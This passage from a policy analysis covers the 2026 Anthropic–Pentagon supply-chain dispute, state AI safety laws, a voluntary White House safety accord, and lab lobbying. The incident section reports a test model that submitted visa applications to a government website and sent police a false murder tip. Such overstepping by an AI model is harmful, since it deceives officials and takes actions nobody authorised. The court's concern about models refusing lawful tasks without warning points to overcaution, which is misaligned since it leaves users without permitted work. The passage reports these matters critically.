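The companies that signed the pledge have accepted no comparable regulator. Their promise to cover costs is useful to households, but the pledge contains nothing about testing models, reporting incidents or limiting what a data center trains. A lab could keep all its promises and still release a dangerous model from the same site. The pledge therefore has no direct effect on safety policy. Indirectly, it could weaken safety policy by calming voters whose opposition gives governors leverage, or strengthen it by leaving those voters free to worry about AI itself.

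OpenAI's March 2025 proposal looks more like Insull's, because OpenAI wanted the federal government to protect it from state rules, much as Insull wanted state commissions to protect his industry from city politics. But Insull accepted binding control of his prices, while OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation. An AI equivalent of the utilities' compact would give a federal agency the power to inspect models and block their release, in exchange for a single set of national rules.

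Such an agency might still end up serving the labs, as the early electricity commissions probably served the utilities. It would also have a harder job, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is, whereas a commission could check a utility's prices against its costs. A lab can also train its models in another country, while a utility couldn't leave its territory.

States have begun attaching conditions to what they give data centers. In June 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced standards that would make developers pay for the new generating capacity they need. His administration wants to grant the state's sales-tax exemption only to projects that meet these standards. It expects the exemption to cost more than $517 million a year by 2030–31. The legislature could add model testing to the standards. However, the exemption would often go to whoever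 owns the building or the servers, and in a rented data center like Lancaster's, that may not be the company that trains the models.

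## National-security services and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

A data center developer that dislikes Pennsylvania's terms can build in Ohio, but a fighter jet manufacturer has one main customer. The Defense Department buys most American weapons, and a few companies supply them. Frontier labs entered this market by selling the department AI models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its model, Claude, for everything the law allows. The Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to make its other contractors stop too.

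### One buyer and a few sellers

In 1993 Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told the heads of the largest weapons makers over dinner that the shrinking post-Cold War budget could not support them all. Industry executives later called the dinner the Last Supper, and a wave of mergers followed. In its 2022 report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*, the Defense Department wrote that the number of large aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s. Tactical missile makers had fallen from 13 to three, and satellite makers from eight to four.

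Some of these markets have only one seller and one buyer. Only Newport News Shipbuilding builds American aircraft carriers, and only the Navy buys them. Neither can walk away, so they bargain over price and schedule.

Federal agencies can bar a contractor from government business for misconduct, normally for up to three years and after giving it a chance to respond. They seldom bar large contractors. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents about a competing rocket. The Air Force moved about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed and lifted the suspension after 20 months. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed merged their launch businesses, which left the Air Force with one supplier of large rockets for years.

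The 2022 report recommended closer scrutiny of mergers and more effort to attract new companies. It also urged the department to negotiate early for rights to technical data, because without them it has to go back to the original maker for repairs and upgrades.

When the military depends on a contractor, the contractor can charge more and receives considerable leniency, but it doesn't normally get a say in how the military uses its products. Lockheed can charge more for a missile because few other companies make one, but its contracts don't restrict whom the Air Force may fire it at. AI labs brought usage restrictions to military contracts from commercial software, where sellers routinely list forbidden uses.

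### Claude's terms of use

The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out what neither side contested.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that summer it made agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

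Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 the Pentagon terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that attack without a human decision) and mass surveillance of Americans.

Both limits were only written terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken them. It also couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

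### The demand for all lawful uses

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

The dispute was over uses of AI that the law permits. Pentagon policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the department can change that policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Agencies can already buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. A model could combine these records into detailed profiles of millions of people, which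 would take human analysts far too long.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Amodei said that Claude could not yet operate such weapons dependably and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic could therefore change its position as models improve, whereas its objection to mass surveillance would get stronger.

From December 2025 to early March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Michael later said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would have had to phone a software vendor in the middle of an operation. Michael cited the proposal as proof that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in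 military decisions. His objection has some force, because a flat prohibition at least tells a commander in advance what the tool can't be used for.

On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. The dispute was becoming public by then. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February.

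Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses, or he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. As an alternative, he raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Using the Act would imply that Claude was too valuable to lose, which is hard to reconcile with the first threat's implication that it was too dangerous to use.

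Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The threat raised the cost of refusing. Anthropic could afford to lose the July agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year, so its willingness to walk away was believable. But it estimated that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government customer can punish a seller far beyond the value of its own purchases, and Newport News Shipbuilding is protected from that mainly because the Navy has no alternative supplier.

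### Two designations

President Trump posted his decision at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

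The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Federal Housing Finance Agency obeyed within days, suspending or ending their use of Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it.

Anthropic received the formal notices on March 4. Hegseth had acted under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude an information technology supplier quickly, without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court, and it filed both cases on March 9.

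| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation of a product |
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25, by 2 votes to 1 |
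| Position in November 2026 | Blocked | In force, with a petition for rehearing pending |

Michael explained the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. He also wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic began to act in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of March 4, with the designation already signed, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

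### The San Francisco ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government then had to show that it would have imposed them anyway.

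The government said it would have done the same without the public statements, because the problem was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin disagreed, partly because the limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon granted clearances and praised the product. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She concluded that officials had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

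She also found that the government should have warned Anthropic and let it respond first. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could access a system in operation, which the company could have told him was impossible. In court, the government no longer defended that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Lin held that Congress wrote the 2010 law to stop covert sabotage, above all by foreign powers and other hostile groups. A supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not acting covertly. The law also required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to congressional committees why they wouldn't work, but he had sent them no such explanation. The government conceded that no law supported his order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

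Lin rejected one claim, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. According to MeriTalk, a news service covering government technology, she permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. She did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the maker of an essential tool keeps control over its lawful uses.

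### The Washington ruling

In the case under the 2018 law, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the oral argument in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the government's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

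In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, outvoted Henderson and upheld the exclusion on September 25. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority considered this ample support for treating Claude as a risk.

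Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This differs from the fear Michael described in March. A company can't switch off an installed model it can't reach, but training can still make the model refuse a task without warning. The Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, which weakens Katsas's argument. The one refusal that Lin described in detail happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

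The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because Anthropic supports AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

Henderson answered that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She read the law as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, and noted that the law's history concerns hostile states.

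### Why the courts disagreed

The difference between the laws explains part of the split. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" can describe a restriction that a company builds in openly, though that is a stretch. The government relied on this difference before the September ruling, when it told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions under separate laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

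The judges also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as well as a designation, while the Washington court reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to stop buying, but a poor reason for the housing finance regulator to stop. Lin's account of the motive is much more convincing for the ban and the order to contractors.

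The evidence on the Pentagon's own decision is mixed. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, and his ultimatum was about the contract term and did not include a demand that Amodei stop talking to the press. Both facts support Katsas. However, Michael gave Anthropic's public statements as a reason for the designation in his memo, and the email he sent two days later is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

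Neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which had paused the government's appeal of her March order until the Washington court decided. The August and September rulings were therefore in effect at the same time. Pentagon contractors could do ordinary business with Anthropic, but they could not use Claude in military work covered by the 2018 designation.

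On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the company argued that the panel had let the Pentagon act with no process beforehand and had passed over straightforward evidence of retaliation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's warning that other American companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

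By late November, the D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to do so because it had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

### What other labs accepted

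OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's post. According to OpenAI, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It said the contract referred to the law and policy of the time, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

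The weapons clause therefore adds little to what the law and Pentagon policy already required, whereas Anthropic wanted to prohibit some legal uses. That is probably why the Pentagon could sign a contract with OpenAI but not with Anthropic. OpenAI did keep some technical control, since it would run the models on its own cloud setup with its own safety filters and its engineers involved.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer, and outsiders can't inspect the filters to check his claim. In principle, though, a filter can block a forbidden request, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do.

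xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline, Axios reported. Google's Gemini had been the first model on GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Google had once gone further than Anthropic. After protests by its employees in 2018, it let a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Meta has allowed American defense agencies to use its Llama models since late 2024, and because anyone can download those models, it has no practical way to enforce conditions on them.

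Under Hegseth's January order, a lab signing a new contract can expect the same demand. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and so did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. OpenAI and Google had already signed or were still selling, but the employees' brief suggests that such a contract could hurt a lab's morale and lead some staff to leave.

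### How hard Claude was to replace

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and he turned out to be mostly right. The Pentagon's technology staff ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days of March 5, or by September 1. In September the department's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to finish that month, according to Constantin.

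The switch took a little longer than planned and happened during a war. In April the military was still using Claude in the conflict with Iran, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The Pentagon could make the switch because it had hired four labs the previous summer and its staff had used Claude Gov for only about a year. The 90 percent figure comes from an official with an interest in showing that the department didn't need Anthropic. It measures how much work was moved, not whether the new models do that work as well.

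Parts of the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. In April the company announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began deploying Mythos around the same time.

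The government had a good substitute for Claude as a general assistant, but at first it probably had none for Mythos. A lab's leverage over a government therefore depends on its lead in an ability that officials care about. That lead may last only months, whereas AT&T's lasted decades.

### What supplying the Pentagon bought Anthropic

Anthropic had some influence for a while. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's two limits for about two years, although no law required them, and negotiated over them for three months when it could have ended the talks immediately. A lab that had refused all military work would have had no contract in which to set limits.

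Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude, and only for as long as the Pentagon accepted them. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the Pentagon gave the work to labs with looser terms. If the aim was to keep AI out of mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the refusal kept only Claude out, and the military was free to use another company's model within the law. Anthropic may still have been right to refuse. Its stated reason was that Claude wasn't safe for these uses, and a supplier that knows its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that purpose.

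The government's best argument is that elected officials should set the rules for war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier could set its own rules, the armed forces would have to work under many different private policies. That is a reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, as even Lin agreed it could, but it doesn't justify telling other companies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

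The dispute also made it riskier for any lab to use a government contract as leverage for safety. Before February 2026, a lab that refused a Pentagon demand could expect to lose the contract. Now it also risks a designation, which one court has upheld, that could harm its commercial business. A large, diversified lab may survive this, as Anthropic did. A smaller lab that needs the Pentagon's money, or is about to raise money from nervous investors, would have much more reason to sign.

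In June, Trump narrowed the suppliers' options further with a presidential memo that requires them to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model the armed forces rely on. The rule addresses the fear that a vendor might sabotage a system in wartime. It also means that a lab needs the government's permission to fix a dangerous flaw it discovers in a model the military is already using.

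## Data centers and AI safety rules in Washington, 2025–2026

While the Pentagon was in a contract dispute with Anthropic, the White House and Congress were deciding what rules should apply to every lab. Data centers came up repeatedly in the same discussions, and once at the same press event. From January 2025 to the fall of 2026, labs and their partners promised hundreds of billions of dollars in construction, and nearly all federal safety policy stayed voluntary. The order of events doesn't fit very well with the idea that the promises caused this leniency.

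### Stargate and the end of Biden's order

On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The companies said they would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Trump said he would use emergency powers to help them get electricity. Altman told Trump that the companies couldn't have done it without him, although work on the Abilene campus had begun in 2024.

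A day earlier, Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. That requirement was the closest thing the United States had to a binding federal safety rule.

Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order in their July 2024 platform, half a year before Stargate, so the timing of the repeal is weak evidence that the two were linked. They objected that the order held back innovation and contained left-wing ideas. Trump also didn't need to repeal it to get data centers. Biden, in his last week in office, had already offered companies federal land for them on conditions that included safety testing.

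The new administration tended to treat safety and construction as competing goals. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety", and gave reliable power plants as his first example.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House set out its general AI strategy in *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan. One of the plan's three parts covers infrastructure and calls for faster environmental reviews, data centers on federal land and a larger power grid. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for faster permits earlier that year.

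The plan also covers safety, but its instructions apply to federal agencies, not companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. Agencies would fund research on how models work internally and how to control them. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary for companies, lists export controls, protection of intellectual property and national-security screening as essential tools against foreign adversaries.

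The White House told agencies that fund AI to consider how heavily a state regulates it, so a state could lose funding for passing a strict law. It also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not define the word. The labs therefore got much of what they wanted on permits but only a weak version of preemption, because preemption itself requires an act of Congress.

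### Three attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure.

Washington explicitly offered states infrastructure money in exchange for giving up their AI safety rules. Split evenly, the money came to $10 million a state, less than 1% of what Ohio's data-center tax exemption cost the state in fiscal 2025. Critics also feared that states that kept their laws could lose older broadband grants worth far more.

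On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the amendment, partly to protect her state's law against copying musicians' voices. Many Republican governors had also objected to the provision. Stargate's promise of $500 billion, made five months earlier, had not persuaded the Senate to give the industry what it most wanted.

That fall, Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Trump then acted without Congress. He couldn't cancel state laws by executive order, so on December 11 he told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found too burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose part of their broadband money.

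In the same order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would exempt state laws on child safety and most state laws on data center infrastructure. A governor could still refuse a data center campus or make it pay for its power, but the bill could override the state's rules for the models that labs train there. The White House (2026) published its proposal, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asked Congress to override unduly burdensome state AI laws. It was still a proposal in summer 2026.

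### What California and New York require

The two main state safety laws are fairly mild. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must:

- publish a plan explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident
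- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The threshold of 10^26 calculations may become outdated because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute.

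New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. It imposes publication requirements on AI companies, gives them 72 hours to report incidents, and creates a state office to oversee them. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter and would have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated that ban out of the law after companies lobbied against it, with no publicly reported offer of a data center.

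Neither state requires outside audits or can stop a release, and both laws apply to a lab wherever it builds.

### A stricter bill stalls in the Senate

The administration's position shifted in 2026 as the models became more dangerous. On June 2, two months after Anthropic limited access to Mythos, Trump signed the order asking labs to submit advanced models for voluntary review. PPC Land (2026) called this a full circle, 17 months after he revoked Biden's order. That slightly overstates the reversal, since Biden's reporting duty was mandatory.

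Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the June order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Lehane said safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions". Labs have little reason to complain about a review they can refuse, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would accept.

Dozens of AI bills were pending in Congress by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

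The draft with the most powerful backers came from Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that relied on aides and others close to the talks because the senators had published no text. The bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

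This would have been close to an AI version of the electric utilities' compact, and a far better trade for safety than OpenAI's March 2025 proposal. A power to block releases is stronger than anything in the California or New York laws, if the agency holding it has the staff and the will to use it. The senators still disagreed about how much power the government would hold and who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

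Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by early on September 29, when Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election. That afternoon the White House announced a voluntary agreement with the labs. The agreement can't have caused the earlier stall, though senators may have known it was coming. It did give anyone who disliked the bill a reason to wait. By October 1 a Republican objection had blocked another AI safety bill, from the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

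### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six executives signed the accord on September 29, 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the compute that labs rent, did not sign. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence," his preferred name for it.

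The accord has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must also keep its models from hacking into other systems.
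2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The third layer goes further than either state law. But as worded in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it has the auditor judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is easier than judging whether they are good enough, so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The company also chooses its own auditor, and the reports go to its board. The four layers do not require the company to show these reports to the government or the public.

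The signers promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They said it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but that they were committing to them regardless.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for those that fall short, but Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that enforcement was an open question. A public promise can have some legal weight because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, but that would be a slow and uncertain way to enforce a safety rule.

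At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. He was taking reporters' questions on the White House driveway after lunch with the executives, who stood behind him. Asked whether this could hurt Republicans in the election, he said the companies would work to make communities "happy" about the construction. He later told reporters that these "very rich, very smart companies" would make "massive contributions to communities". He had already promoted the Ratepayer Protection Pledge for the same reason.

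The accord and the remarks about data centers came from the same people on the same day, as one would expect of a package deal, but nobody has reported that either depended on the other. The four layers have nothing to do with data centers, and the companies were building before the lunch and would have continued regardless. The president did publicly support the executives' construction plans, and he asked for no binding rules in return.

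Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing frontier development among the signers, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". But David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) thought Sacks was treating the accord as if no more work were needed.

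Amodei can point to the sentence about future laws, while Sacks can point out that no such laws exist. Who is right depends mostly on whether Congress later writes the four layers into law or uses them as a reason not to pass one. The Kingsbury Commitment of 1913 is a discouraging precedent because AT&T's voluntary promises replaced a lawsuit, and Congress then relaxed one of them. However, a lab that already pays for outside audits has less reason to fight a law requiring its competitors to do the same.

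### An order without a penalty

At the start of October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

Within days it had its first case. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

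On October 9 the task force replied with a statement requiring all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

The demand goes beyond the accord, whose four layers send reports only as far as a company's own board. It also covers more than the state laws do. California defines a critical incident as one involving deaths, injuries or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the visa applications would probably not have qualified. But as Curi and colleagues pointed out, the task force cited no law giving it this authority and named no penalty.

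| | What a lab has to do | Who learns of an incident, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model | The state, within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger) | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a safety plan | The state, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
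| White House accord | Set up four layers of control | The company's board | None |
| October 9 statement | Disclose incidents and repair the harm | The government, the people affected and the public, immediately | None stated |

Labs may still comply with a White House demand that has no statute behind it. The task force's leaders include the chairman of the FTC, which can investigate almost any company, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who argued for excluding Anthropic from military supply. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is in charge of building the reporting system. A lab that has watched Anthropic lose its Pentagon work will take a request from him seriously. It may also hesitate to give him embarrassing facts about its models, which would make incident reports less honest.

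The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

### Lobbying, donations and polls

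Labs also influence policy in ordinary ways unrelated to data centers, such as lobbying. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, adds up the federal lobbying disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The three companies spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

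These sums are small for such companies. By the Carnegie estimate, a five-day delay at a single 100-megawatt data center costs its owner about as much as all three companies together spent on lobbying in the quarter. If lobbying gets permits approved a week sooner, it pays for itself regardless of its effect on safety rules.

Individuals gave much more. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. He also helped launch Leading the Future, a committee that started with more than $100 million and supports one national AI framework instead of separate state laws. It has spent money to oppose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

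Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, and POGO notes that some companies want more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The lobbying totals don't show whether a company was asking for a stricter rule, a looser one or a faster permit.

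Public opinion and most of the money were on opposite sides. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17–20, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing. Trump met the executives five weeks before the election, when he had good reason to look tough on the labs, but he chose to let them police themselves.

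### OpenAI's plan for after the election

OpenAI expected Washington to be less friendly after the November 3 midterm elections. Two days before the vote, Lehane described the company's four-part plan to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Behind the Curtain*. Two of the parts concern safety rules and data centers.

The first is a campaign in Congress for mandatory safeguards on the most powerful AI systems. Lehane calls them "speed limits" and says they would keep people in control of the technology. VandeHei and Allen do not report what the limits would apply to. A cap on training compute, a waiting period before release and a ban on letting models improve themselves without supervision would all fit the phrase, and they would cost OpenAI very different amounts.

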